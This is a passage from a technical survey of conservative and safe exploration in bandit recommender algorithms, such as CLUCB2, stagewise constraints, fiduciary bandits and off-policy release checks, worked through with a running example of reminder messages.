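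The first change concerns rewards already earned. CLUCB works out from the model what past candidates must at least have been worth. CLUCB2 adds up the rewards that users actually gave and subtracts a margin for luck of

σ√(2mL) + 2L/3, where L = ln(3m²/δ).

This margin doesn't depend on the number of features, while CLUCB's grows with √d. A single margin also covers all the candidates together. In the running example, the total received from twenty candidates averaging 8.6% should exceed the margin after about 1,550 showings in all. Conservative UCB with its simple interval needed about 4,300 showings of the best candidate alone.

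CLUCB2 also changes what happens when the most promising option fails the safety test. In that case, CLUCB shows the default, whereas CLUCB2 tests every option and shows the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass, provided this bound exceeds the default's reward.

The 2020 experiments compared these changes on 70 random problems of each type, and the reported results are for the problem where CLUCB2 gained least over the older method.

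| Setting | Received rewards alone | Choice among safe options alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate arms, yes-or-no rewards, a million rounds | 43% less regret | 12% less | more than 51% less |
| 30 options with 100 features | not the main source of gain | 38% less | 38% less |

Another test used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people from the Jester dataset. CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB when α was 0.01 and the tenth-best joke was the default. But each run simulated one person answering 100,000 times with a fixed taste, which no real user would do.

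The paper also relaxes the constraint so that it applies only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the algorithm may fall behind as long as showing the default until the next one would make up the difference. With a checkpoint every 10,000 users and α = 0.05, the operator in the running example could show untested candidates to the first 500 users in a row, whereas a constraint on every round would allow them for one user in twenty. Using checkpoints speeds up learning, but all the early losses fall on the users who arrive first.

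### Estimating the default without counting its uncertainty twice

An operator may know that the default gets 10% overall without knowing what it gets from each kind of user. Kazerouni and colleagues give a second version of their test for a default whose rewards are unknown. It cancels the fallback rounds against the requirement, as Wu and colleagues' formula does. It then checks that a lower bound on the candidates' total, plus α times a lower bound on what the default earned in fallback rounds, is at least (1 − α) times an upper bound on what the default would have earned in the exploratory rounds. The regret added by the constraint rises to the order of d²Δ_max/(αr)², so the algorithm no longer benefits from a default that leaves room for improvement.

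This test counts shared uncertainty twice, as separate bounds did in Cheng's example of two identical options. This also happens when the options differ but share some features.

Suppose the default has features (1, 0) and a candidate has features (1, 1). The estimated coefficients are 0.10 and 0.03, with uncertainties of ±0.05 and ±0.02.

| | Lowest | Estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5% | 10% | 15% |
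| Candidate | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| Candidate minus default | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |

Subtracting the default's highest value from the candidate's lowest gives −0.09, or −9 points, so the candidate seems as if it could be much worse. The separate bounds subtract 0.12 from the estimated difference of 0.03, with 0.07 for the candidate and 0.05 for the default. But the first coefficient contributes equally to both messages, so it cancels when the difference is bounded directly. Only the second coefficient's uncertainty of 0.02 remains, and the candidate is better by at least 0.01, or one point. If the two coefficients have an elliptical confidence set instead of varying independently, the separate bounds subtract about 0.10 and the direct bound subtracts about 0.02.

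Cheng's contrast certificates apply this to the constraint. They subtract (1 − α) times the default's features from the candidate's, then compute one lower bound for the result. With α = 0.05, a little of the first coefficient's uncertainty remains, and the deduction for uncertainty is 0.0225 instead of 0.1175. By the triangle inequality, this bound is never worse than the one from bounding the candidate and the default separately on the same data.

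This helps less when the operator already knows the default well. If a long record had narrowed the first coefficient to ±0.001, the penalty for using separate bounds would be about 0.022, and there would be almost nothing to gain. The method is therefore most useful for a newly written default, or for groups of users with little data.

The simulations that produced Cheng's fallback rates, reported earlier, drew 32 new candidates each round, with 256 runs per setting. Total reward compared with the default's was as follows.

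| Method | Varied past data | Past data on the default only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | +0.8% | +0.1% |
| Separate bounds, past rounds revalued | +1.2% | +0.3% |
| Direct bound | +5.6% | +0.1% |
| Direct bound, past rounds revalued | +6.1% | +1.9% |
| No constraint | +6.1% | +2.7% |

Revaluing past rounds helped little with separate bounds, so most of the gain came from bounding the difference. When all the past data were about the default, bounding the difference wasn't enough by itself, and the unconstrained algorithm broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs.

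These simulations were built to have linear rewards. Cheng acknowledges that the study doesn't establish how the method performs with nonlinear rewards or on live retail traffic.

### When users only compare two items

In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, each item has a hidden utility, and the probability that a user prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Adding the same amount to every utility would therefore not change the data.

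CLUCB's test fails here because it requires a lower bound on total utility, and the general level of utility can't be learned from comparisons. In the example above, uncertainty about the shared coefficient made the test wasteful until more data arrived, but with comparisons that uncertainty never shrinks. The paper constructs a case with two items per round in which the default is always the worse one, so showing either item satisfies the constraint. The transferred test still falls back to the default in at least (1 − α)/2 of all rounds, or 47.5% at α = 0.05, however long it runs. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

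The failure applies to the unchanged test. The paper notes that if an algorithm knows the default's utilities, it could add estimated differences to them, and the unknown level would cancel as in Cheng's method.

The paper's own algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, scores each item by its probability of beating the best available item, which avoids absolute levels. The best item scores exactly 1/2 because it would tie with itself, so this score doesn't have to be estimated from data. If a pair's average utility is at most c below the best item's, the better item in the pair scores at least 1/2 − c/4. The constraint requires the total score of the better item in each pair to stay above (1 − α) times the default's. MaxInP-BC discards items that are clearly worse than another, then proposes the most uncertain remaining pair. It shows that pair if the lower bound on the better item's score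 keeps the exploration budget from going negative.

The fallback also had to change, because comparing the default with itself would give a random result and no information. MaxInP-BC instead pairs the default with the promising item expected to be most informative. The pair is safe because the constraint counts only the better of the two items.

In simulations with 50 items and α = 0.05, the unconstrained algorithm's average total score fell to 84% of the default's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%. The tuned confidence intervals were only one-twentieth as wide as the theory requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover these results. The method also assumes that a user who sees one good item and one poor one is about as well off as a user who sees only the good one. That may be true of two film suggestions shown side by side, but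 it isn't true of two reminders, because the poor one also affects the user.

### Rewards that are not linear

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, replace the weighted sum with any function that a regression method, such as a neural network, can learn. They use costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and total cost must stay below (1 + α) times the default's. The same α therefore permits a different loss than it would with rewards. If a non-response costs 1 and a response costs 0, a reminder with a 10% response rate has an average cost of 0.90. Setting α to 0.05 allows a cost of 0.945, which means a response rate of 5.5% and a loss of nearly half the responses. To limit that loss to 5%, the operator would have to set α to about 0.0056.

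Confidence sets are hard to construct for neural networks, so their main algorithm, C-SquareCB, explores at random according to predicted cost. Apart from the option with the lowest prediction, which gets the remaining probability, each of the K options has probability

1 / (K + γ × (its predicted cost − the lowest predicted cost)).

With 20 options and γ = 1,000, an option that looks as good as the leader gets 5% of users, and one that looks four percentage points worse gets 1.7%. C-SquareCB draws an option this way and then applies a safety test, which adds up the predicted losses from past exploration, the known losses from showing the default, the predicted loss of the new option, and a margin for prediction error. Predictions for individual users may be poor as long as their combined error stays within the margin.

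The margin is 16√(m(R + ln(4/δ))), where m is the number of exploratory rounds and R, which is at least 1, measures how much worse the regression method predicts than the best function in its class. After 100 exploratory rounds with δ = 0.05, the margin is at least 371. If each showing of the default contributes 0.005 toward the margin, an operator would need about 74,000 showings to cover it, so the guarantee isn't practical for small differences in response rate.

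The experiments turned six public classification datasets into bandit problems. Each class was an option, with a loss of 0.01 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one. Over 5,000 rounds, C-SquareCB and a variant, C-FastCB, had lower regret than conservative linear UCB. They also kept to the constraint, while versions without a safety test broke it in some rounds. But the default chose the same class for every input, which makes it easy to beat, so the results are weak evidence that these algorithms would improve on a message that people have written with care.

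The second algorithm in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* adapts this approach to pairwise comparisons. In simulations with nonlinear utilities and α = 0.02, it satisfied the constraint but had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, which violated the constraint for about the first 190 rounds. Always using the baseline had 2.47 times the regret of the conservative algorithm.

### When the model is wrong

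Deb and colleagues still assume that the true cost function belongs to the class their regression method can learn. In the linear case, this means that some list of coefficients gives the right expected reward for every user and option. If no such list exists, the confidence set cannot contain it, and the failure probability δ no longer describes the risk.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a common measure of this problem, in which a model is ε-misspecified if its error is at most ε for every option in every round. Suppose the operator in the opening example leaves out the feature for new users. The model then predicts 10.3% for everyone who gets the candidate, which is 6.3 percentage points too high for new users, so ε is 0.063. The total is still right as long as 30% of users are new. If an advertising campaign raises that share to 80%, the candidate's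 true rate falls to 5.8%, while an estimate based on a lot of old data stays near 10.3%. CLUCB would keep allowing the candidate even though it now gets 42% fewer responses than the default.

The algorithm can also cause such a shift through its own choices. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2020), in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, simulated users with a single feature x between 0 and 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while option 2 always gives 0.5. Straight lines fit option 1's rewards badly, but choosing the option with the higher best-fitting line is still right for every user. LinUCB, a standard linear upper-confidence-bound method, came close to this policy within a few hundred rounds. It then showed option 1 almost only to users above 0.5, where the reward is always 1, so the fitted line drifted away from the best overall fit and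 regret per round began to rise again.

They also show that even when the model's average error is arbitrarily small, LinUCB's confidence intervals can converge on a policy with high regret when given data from the best policy. CLUCB uses the same kind of interval for its safety test, so if the model is wrong, more data may narrow the test's intervals without making the test more accurate.

Allowing for the error makes the intervals much wider. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), a regression on all the data would need a confidence radius that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which makes the usual regret bound meaningless. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) proves a regret bound of order d√T + ε√d × T for a method that doesn't need to know ε. With five features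 (d = 5) and an error of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), the second term is 0.022 responses per user, while the cumulative constraint in the running example allows a loss of only 0.005. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an upper bound on regret against the best option, but they suggest that a model has to be very accurate to support a tolerance this small.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues address this by assigning a fixed share of users at random and requiring the fitted model to stay close to the best fit on that random sample. Their method has no baseline constraint, but an operator with a tolerance of 5% could give random candidates to about 5% of users and stay within that limit, as in the plain test described earlier.

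CLUCB2 protects more directly by using received rewards, because its margin for luck doesn't assume that the model is linear. The safety test uses the model only for the lower bound on the option about to be shown. If that bound is too high, the total can fall short of the requirement by at most one response, and the next test uses the reward the user gave. Deb and colleagues considered a test based on received costs for their nonlinear setting, but chose predictions because they couldn't otherwise limit how often the algorithm falls back on the default.

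This protection still requires the operator to know the default's reward for each kind of user. Suppose 13% of regular users and 3% of new ones respond to the default, but the operator knows only the overall rate of 10%. The algorithm sends the default to new users and candidates to regular ones. Among 100 users, 30 are new, and the algorithm uses the overall rate to count three responses from them. The regular users then need to provide only 6.5 responses for the test to pass at α = 0.05. Since the new users actually provide 0.9, the total can fall to 7.4 responses, where the default would have brought in 10. The test doesn't detect this 26% loss.

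## Protecting each recommendation rather than the total

All the constraints described so far apply to a running total, so good results for some users can offset bad results for others. In the running example with α = 0.05, 10,000 showings of the human-written default build up a budget of 50 responses. The next 526 users could then all get a message that nobody responds to, and the total would still satisfy the constraint. Conservative UCB usually uses its budget as it goes, but it also builds up a surplus once it has found a better candidate.

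The objection to this runs as follows:

1. The users are different people, and a good recommendation to one does nothing for another.
2. The cumulative constraint limits only the sum of their rewards.
3. It therefore allows an operator to give some people something far worse than the default, even when the operator expects it to be worse.
4. An operator should not do this to anyone, however well other users have done.

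If the same people get a reminder every week, an operator could dispute the first premise, because each person then receives both gains and losses. An operator could also reject the last premise by arguing that everyone benefits from what the system has learned from others, though the earliest users benefit least. If the operator chooses at random who gets an untested message, everyone faces the same small risk beforehand. A 5% chance of a useless message lowers a person's expected response rate only from 10% to 9.5%. These replies seem reasonable for reminders, which people can ignore, but they are much weaker for medical advice or for a service that each person uses only once.

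### A floor under every recommendation

The stagewise constraint applies the tolerance to each round separately. For every round t, it requires

μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀.

In the running example, every message shown must have a true response rate of at least 9.5%. The default, the best candidate and the four candidates that equal the default pass. The fifteen weak candidates fail, even if only one user sees them. The following sequence satisfies the cumulative constraint after every user but violates the stagewise constraint 1,000 times.

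| Users | Response rate of the message | Expected total so far | Total required | Recommendations below 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| 10,001 to 10,500 | 2% | 1,010 | 997.5 | 500 |
| 10,501 to 11,000 | 8% | 1,050 | 1,045 | 500 |

The reverse can't happen, because if every recommendation is above the floor, the total is too.

The true rates are unknown, so an algorithm can satisfy the constraint only with some probability. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires that, in each round t, the chosen action's expected reward is at least b with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Here b is any level below the baseline's known expected reward, such as (1 − α)μ₀.

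The choice of δₜ matters because the definition counts the algorithm's own random choices in this probability. With a constant δₜ of 0.05, an operator could send a terrible message to a random 5% of users forever and still satisfy the definition. Khezeli and Bitar prevent this in their simulations by making δₜ proportional to 1/t², so that the failure probabilities add up to 0.1. Their proof that the stagewise constraint implies the cumulative one also requires this sum to be bounded.

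### Exploring through small deviations

A strict floor makes it hard to explore. An untested message might get no responses, so an algorithm that has to be sure of a 9.5% response rate can't show it to even one user. Under the cumulative constraint, showing the default 19 times was enough to cover the risk of showing an untested message once, but past successes don't count when each recommendation has to meet the floor.

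Khezeli and Bitar get around this by assuming that the algorithm can blend its options. Their example is a combination of medical treatments. If reward is linear, a mixture of 95% baseline treatment and 5% something else earns 95% of the baseline's reward plus 5% of the other treatment's. A small enough share of the unknown treatment therefore can't do much harm. Their algorithm, SEGE, does the following in each round:

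1. It estimates the coefficients of a linear reward model and builds a confidence set around them, as CLUCB does.
2. It finds the action that would be best if the estimates were exactly right.
3. It takes that action if the action's lower confidence bound is at least b and the data so far contain enough variation in every direction.
4. Otherwise it starts from a safe action and moves a fraction ρ of the way towards a random one. The safe action is the baseline until some other action has a lower confidence bound at least as high as the baseline's known reward.

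In the simulation, the actions were points in a disc of radius 1, the baseline earned 2.24, and the floor was 80% of that, which allowed a loss of 0.448. Points in the disc are at most 2 apart, and the assumed limit on the coefficients means that moving a distance of 1 changes the reward by at most 1. Moving 22.4% of the way from the baseline action to any other point therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.448, which keeps it at or above the floor.

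SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs, while CLUCB fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, but its growth slowed later as SEGE needed fewer exploratory rounds.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, allow the baseline action to change from round to round and replace the greedy choice with Thompson sampling, restricted to actions whose lower confidence bound is above the floor. They prove that the number of rounds in which the algorithm falls back on a slightly altered baseline grows only with the logarithm of T, where Khezeli and Bitar's proof allowed √T. However, if the baseline may already be the best action, the bound grows with 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance α can multiply it by 16.

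Small deviations from the default are safe but reveal little. Suppose an operator could blend two reminders, and the untested one might get no responses. With α = 0.05, the operator could move 5% of the way from the default towards the untested reminder. If the untested reminder was two percentage points better, the blend would be only 0.1 points better, and detecting that would take about 400 times as many users as detecting the full two-point difference.

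*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) applies the same blending step to a network of learning systems that share information with their neighbours and all take the same action. The floor applies to the average reward across the network in each round, so it doesn't protect every participant. If a default gets a 10% response rate at each of two sites and a new action gets 13% at one and 7% at the other, the new action passes, although the second site loses 30% of its responses.

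### Why two texts don't blend

These methods require a convex set of actions, meaning that any weighted average of two possible actions is also a possible action. Doses and prices can be averaged this way, but texts can't. If an operator replaces one sentence in twenty of a reminder with a sentence from another, the result is a new text, and there is no reason to expect its response rate to be 95% of the first reminder's rate plus 5% of the second's.

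Sending the candidate to a random 5% of users produces the right average only across people, because each person still gets one whole text.

An operator choosing between separate texts therefore needs some evidence about a candidate, beyond the default's own record, before the first user sees it. A linear model can provide this if earlier messages with similar features did well, since the candidate's lower confidence bound may already be above 9.5%.

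An operator could also set a lower floor. If the operator knows from experience that reviewed messages never get less than 8%, a tolerance of 0.2 would allow all twenty candidates in the running example from the start. The stagewise constraint alone would then permit a 20% loss overall, so the operator would probably want to add a cumulative constraint with a smaller tolerance.

### Changing one item in a list

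Many recommenders show a list, and an operator can explore by changing part of it. In *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018) similarly object that the cumulative constraint and an ordinary test on a small share of traffic both allow a user to get a list in which every item is terrible. They also cite research by Schnabel and colleagues, who concluded that it is better to explore a little in every list than to show a few lists made up entirely of exploratory items.

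Katariya and colleagues' constraint compares a new list with the default list item by item. If each list has K items, it must be possible to pair each new item with a different default item so that at least (1 − α)K of the new items are as good as their partners or better. They study the case α = 1/K, where at most one new item may be worse than its partner.

Their algorithm, I-UCB, works in rounds of K users:

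1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for every item.
2. It forms an exploratory list from the K items with the highest upper bounds.
3. It forms a trusted list. A new item can replace a default item here only if its lower bound is higher than the default item's known average. If that average is unknown, the algorithm uses the default item's upper bound instead.
4. It pairs the items in the two lists and shows each of the K users the trusted list with one item swapped for its exploratory partner.

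With ten films, each user sees nine trusted films and one that may be new. The algorithm must update the trusted list, because if it always kept nine of the original films, it could never reach the best list. Showing each user at most one new film slows learning. An unconstrained algorithm can try ten new films on one user, but I-UCB needs ten users to try that many, and its regret bound contains an extra factor of K − 1.

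Katariya and colleagues tested I-UCB on 200 popular films from MovieLens, a public dataset of a million ratings. In the first test, the algorithm had to find the ten most attractive films, and the default list contained the films ranked 11th to 20th. In the second, the list had to include one film from each of ten genres, and the default was the second most attractive film in each. I-UCB never broke the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm broke it more than 16,000 times in the first test and 158,000 times in the second, or about once in every three lists. I-UCB's regret was higher, but less than nine times that of the unconstrained algorithm, as the theory predicts.

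The design of these tests favoured interleaving, because a simulated user found a film attractive if the real person had rated it at all, regardless of its position in the list or the films around it. Katariya and colleagues acknowledge that real clicks depend on position.

The constraint also limits how many items may be worse but not how bad they may be. If each of ten articles gets a click from 10% of readers, replacing one with an article that nobody clicks on reduces expected clicks by 10%. That satisfies Katariya and colleagues' constraint but would break a rule that the whole list may lose at most 5% of its value. A reader can skip one bad article in ten, so this may be acceptable for a news page. The constraint doesn't help an operator who sends a single reminder, because replacing that one item replaces the whole list.

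### Allowing a limited number of violations

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dri-MED, which can choose between separate options without blending them. In return, it drops the requirement that violations almost never happen.

In each episode, every user in a fixed group gets one recommendation. Users may weigh outcomes differently. For example, one farmer may want the largest harvest while another wants a reliable one. The control policy is a known rule for choosing options, possibly at random. A violation occurs whenever a user's expected reward is below (1 − α) times what the control policy would have given that user, so a gain for one user can't offset a loss for another.

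Das and colleagues also allow contexts to change between episodes, but they assume that these changes affect how noisy the rewards are and not their averages. They argue that this assumption is natural if the experimenter measures each option's effect as a difference from a control at the same site. It would not hold for a candidate whose advantage over the default fades as people get used to it.

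Dri-MED gives less weight to noisy observations and to old ones. It estimates the control policy's reward optimistically, which makes the floor stricter, and then assigns each option a probability. This probability is lower the further the option's estimated reward is behind the leader's. It drops again if the option's lower confidence bound is below the floor, and this drop is larger after apparent violations. Unsafe options become unlikely but remain possible. While some options have too little data, Dri-MED also reserves half of the probability for them, whether or not they look safe. Another weakness is that it calculates a single floor per episode from an average over users, although the constraint counts violations user by user.

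Das and colleagues prove that the expected number of violations is at most of the order of d, the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound in the proof is 12d times a logarithm, plus 2, which comes to 50 violations with four features and a logarithm of 1. It doesn't grow in proportion to traffic, which is an advantage for a large service. But the bound is on the average over possible runs, and it doesn't limit how bad each violation is. Most violations probably also fall on the earliest recommendations, when the algorithm has the least data.

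The simulations had ten users, five options, 1,000 episodes and a tolerance of 0.1, with 128 runs for each pattern of change. Dri-MED's true violation rate fell to nearly zero after an initial period of exploration. The best of four competing algorithms had about ten times as much regret as Dri-MED, and all four kept breaking the safety constraint. None of them was designed to meet one, so the results don't show how Dri-MED compares with other cautious methods. The control policy was each user's median option, so two of the five options were better. A strong human-written default would leave far fewer safe alternatives.

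### What a system may knowingly recommend

The methods above define safety by true average rewards, which the operator doesn't know. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) define it by expected rewards, given the information the system has when it makes each recommendation. They argue that users could see ordinary exploration as a betrayal of trust, because the system sometimes recommends things that are expected to leave them worse off. The term "fiduciary" comes from law, where it means someone who must use everything they know to act in a client's interest.

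Taken literally, this duty would require the system to recommend whatever currently looks best, so it would rarely learn anything. Bahar and colleagues propose two weaker standards. Ex-post individual rationality forbids recommending any option whose expected reward, given all the system knows, is lower than the default's. Ex-ante individual rationality lets the system choose a recommendation at random, as long as the lottery's overall expected reward is at least the default's.

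They illustrate the difference with three options that have fixed but unknown rewards. The default's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30, the second option's from 0 to 20, and the third's from 0 to 10. Before anyone tries them, they are worth 15, 10 and 5 on average. The first user gets the default. Suppose its reward is 8. The system may then recommend the second option under either standard, because 10 is more than 8. It cannot recommend the third option by itself, but the ex-ante standard allows a lottery with a 60% chance of the second option and a 40% chance of the third, which is worth exactly 8 on average.

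If the second option then turns out to be worth 14, the system can use that surplus to try the untested third option. A lottery that picks the second option with probability one-third and the third with probability two-thirds again has an expected value of 8. Under the ex-post standard, the system could never try the third option.

The order of exploration therefore matters. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same team, gives an example with a safe option worth 0 and four risky ones worth 2, 1, −1 and −2 on average. If the system tries the two promising options alone and both turn out to be bad, it has nothing left to offset the expected losses from the other two and must use the safe option forever. It does better to start with a lottery that picks the first option one-third of the time and the third option two-thirds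 of the time, which is worth 0 on average. Pairing any promising option with the least bad of the unpromising ones is optimal over a long enough period, provided that the unpromising options' reward distributions have a clear order from better to worse.

A strong default can rule out all exploration under both standards. In the running example, the default gets a 10% response rate and an untested candidate is expected to get 8.6%, so any lottery between them has an expected rate below 10%. If the operator had already found the 12% candidate by some other means, the other nineteen would average about 8.4%, and the ex-ante standard would allow lotteries that give up to about 56% of users one of those nineteen.

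With a tolerance of 5%, the operator could immediately start giving untested messages to 36% of users, the same share as under a cumulative constraint when the operator knows the candidates' average. But every user now faces acceptable odds, and the operator can't use good results from earlier users to justify worse odds for a later group. This supports the operator's earlier reply about sharing the risk at random, though randomizing doesn't improve the outcome for a user who draws an 8% message.

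These protections can greatly reduce average reward. Bahar and colleagues construct cases with 20 options and rewards from 0 to 20 in which the best unconstrained system achieves more than 12 times the average reward of the best system that satisfies the ex-ante standard. Such cases are extreme, and the ratio is at most 8/7 when the alternatives' rewards are evenly spread and the default looks only slightly better at the outset.

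The calculations also assume that one trial permanently settles what an option's reward is. A single user's reaction provides very little information about a response rate, so the definitions apply to reminders more easily than the algorithms do.

### Safe on average and safe in outcome

Even an option that is safe in expectation can turn out badly for the person who gets it. The companion paper acknowledges that its definition ignores variance, and suggests replacing the reward with a function of it that penalises bad results more heavily. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead put a limit on the result itself. Their system chooses a single number between 0 and 1, such as the strength of a dose, and observes both a benefit and a cost. If Cₜ is the cost that actually occurs in round t and τ is the highest acceptable cost, they require

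P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Most earlier work on costs required only that the expected cost stay below τ. Suppose a full dose has an average cost of 0.5, with random variation of typical size 0.5, and τ is also 0.5. A constraint on expected cost allows the full dose, although the actual cost will exceed the limit about half the time. Dragazis and Pacchiano add a margin for random variation, so the dose must satisfy

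g × (average cost + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is the dose's strength relative to a full dose and κ is the size of the variation. With δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.22, and the largest permitted strength is 29%. A lower dose reduces both the average cost and its variation.

Since the true average cost is unknown, the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of it and an optimistic estimate of the benefit. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that constrained only the expected cost. The margin is cautious because it has to work for many kinds of noise. With normally distributed noise, the 29% dose in the example would exceed the limit less than 1% of the time rather than 5%, which may help explain why violations were so rare.

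The method depends on being able to lower the dose, and a dose of zero is always safe. An operator might use a similar method to decide how often to send reminders, but not which text to send.

An operator also can't demand a response to every reminder, so it makes more sense to limit harmful outcomes. If the harm either happens or doesn't, as with a complaint, the two kinds of constraint are identical, so requiring a 98% chance of no complaint is the same as limiting the expected complaint rate to 2%. They differ when harm varies in size, as with money spent on bad advice, because a message with a low average cost may still cost a few people a lot.

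## Checking a candidate on logged data before users see it

Every method so far learns how good a candidate is by showing it to users. If a service already varies what it shows, its operator can also learn from the log, which records the option each user got and how that user reacted. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It can reveal a bad policy before release, but only if the log contains enough of the choices that the policy would make.

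### Reweighting the log

Averaging the rewards in the log gives the performance of the old policy. Inverse propensity weighting adjusts this average to fit a new one. The propensity pᵢ is the probability with which the old policy chose option aᵢ for user i, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would choose the same option for a user with features xᵢ. If rᵢ is the reward and n the number of users, the estimate is

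(1/n) × the sum over all users of rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ.

Suppose the candidate gets a response from 13% of regular users and 4% of new ones, while the human-written reminder gets 10% from both. The operator has sent the candidate to a random 10% of 10,000 users and the reminder to the rest, and now wants to know what would happen if every regular user got the candidate and every new user got the reminder.

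| Users in the log | Number | Responses | Weight | Weighted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users who got the candidate | 700 | 91 | 10 | 910 |
| New users who got the reminder | 2,700 | 270 | 1.11 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 6,600 | 642 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 1,210 responses, or 12.1% of 10,000 users, which is the rate this policy would achieve. The operator gets this figure without ever running the policy, and can use the same log to evaluate any other way of dividing the two messages among users.

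The estimate is noisier than a live test of the same size, because the responses of 700 people, each counted ten times, stand in for those of all 7,000 regular users. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) recommends checking the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 10,000 log entries have an effective sample size of about 1,360. The paper gives a worse case, in which a system with 20 options explores uniformly at random 10% of the time. If a new policy agrees with the system on half of its choices and otherwise picks at random, the effective sample size is 1% of the log.

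The weights also depend on correct propensities. Microsoft's Virtual Agent, the support bot in that paper, seeded its random choices with an identifier that was supposed to be unique to each user. When the identifier started coming through empty for a large share of the data, the offline estimates stopped matching the live results. Rules that override the system's choice afterwards cause a similar problem, because they make it hard to work out how likely the final choice was.

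### From an estimate to a release rule

An operator who releases every policy with a promising estimate will release some that were merely lucky. A safer rule is to release a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is at least as high as the baseline's. One common bound subtracts the following margin from the estimate:

√(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here s² is the variance of the weighted rewards and b is their largest possible value, which is 10 in the example. With δ = 0.05, the margin after 10,000 users is about 3.5 percentage points, so the lower bound is 8.6%. The operator should keep the default, even though the new policy is better. If the response rates stay as expected, the lower bound reaches 10% after about 23,000 users.

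A log that covers many candidates has to be much larger. Suppose the operator in the running example splits a random 5% of users evenly among the twenty candidates, giving each a propensity of 0.25% and a weight of 400. After 100,000 users, the lower bound for the 12% candidate is still below 3%. It reaches 10% after about 1.2 million users, or 3,000 showings of that candidate. Conservative UCB needed about ten times as many showings to reach a slightly lower level, because its intervals have to hold for every candidate in every round, whereas the bound here is valid only for a single check of one policy.

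This kind of release rule goes back to *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015 alongside a paper on the bounds. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* that the procedure caps very large weights, using a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. If rewards can't be negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the lower bound remains valid.

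Kiyohara and colleagues also point out that the bound holds only if the operator chose the policy without using the data used to check it. A policy trained on a log tends to fit responses that were favorable by chance, and checking it on the same log would then inflate its estimated performance.

### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, turned this check into a continuous process. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm, or SEA, starts with the baseline in charge and a copy of it in training. For each user, it does the following:

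1. It lets the policy in charge choose an option, and logs the user's features, the option, its propensity and the reward.
2. It adjusts the policy in training to make well-rewarded choices more likely, weighting each reward by the inverse of its propensity.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound for the policy in training and an upper one for the policy in charge, using the whole log.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, it puts the new policy in charge.

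Exploration comes from the last step, because the new policy makes choices that the baseline seldom or never made, and these enter the log and improve the next policy. In the example with regular and new users, SEA would switch after about 36,000 users, later than the 23,000 above, because it also allows for uncertainty about the current policy.

Under SEA's theorem, the algorithm avoids deploying a worse policy at any given time with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% at δ = 0.05. But SEA compares the policies after every user, and the theorem doesn't limit the chance of at least one bad switch over a million comparisons. SEA also trains and checks the new policy on the same log, so it doesn't meet the independence condition that Kiyohara and colleagues describe. Even so, Jagerman and colleagues saw no deployment of a worse policy in their experiments.

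The experiments simulated two tasks. In classification, the algorithm assigned each item to one of 10 to 53 classes and learned only whether it was rewarded. In document retrieval, it ranked search results for simulated users who clicked on some of them. Rewards were nearly random in the noisy settings, where, for example, a correct class earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. The table gives total reward compared with the baseline's. For rankings, the unit is NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top.

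| Task | Rounds | Learning without a safety check | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, exact rewards | 1 million | +352,940 | +337,578 |
| News articles (RCV1), noisy rewards | 100,000 | −1,362 | +707 |
| Search results (Istella-s), noisy clicks | 10 million | −138,289 | 0 |
| Search results (MSLR-WEB10K), noisy clicks | 10 million | +849,714 | +0.8 |

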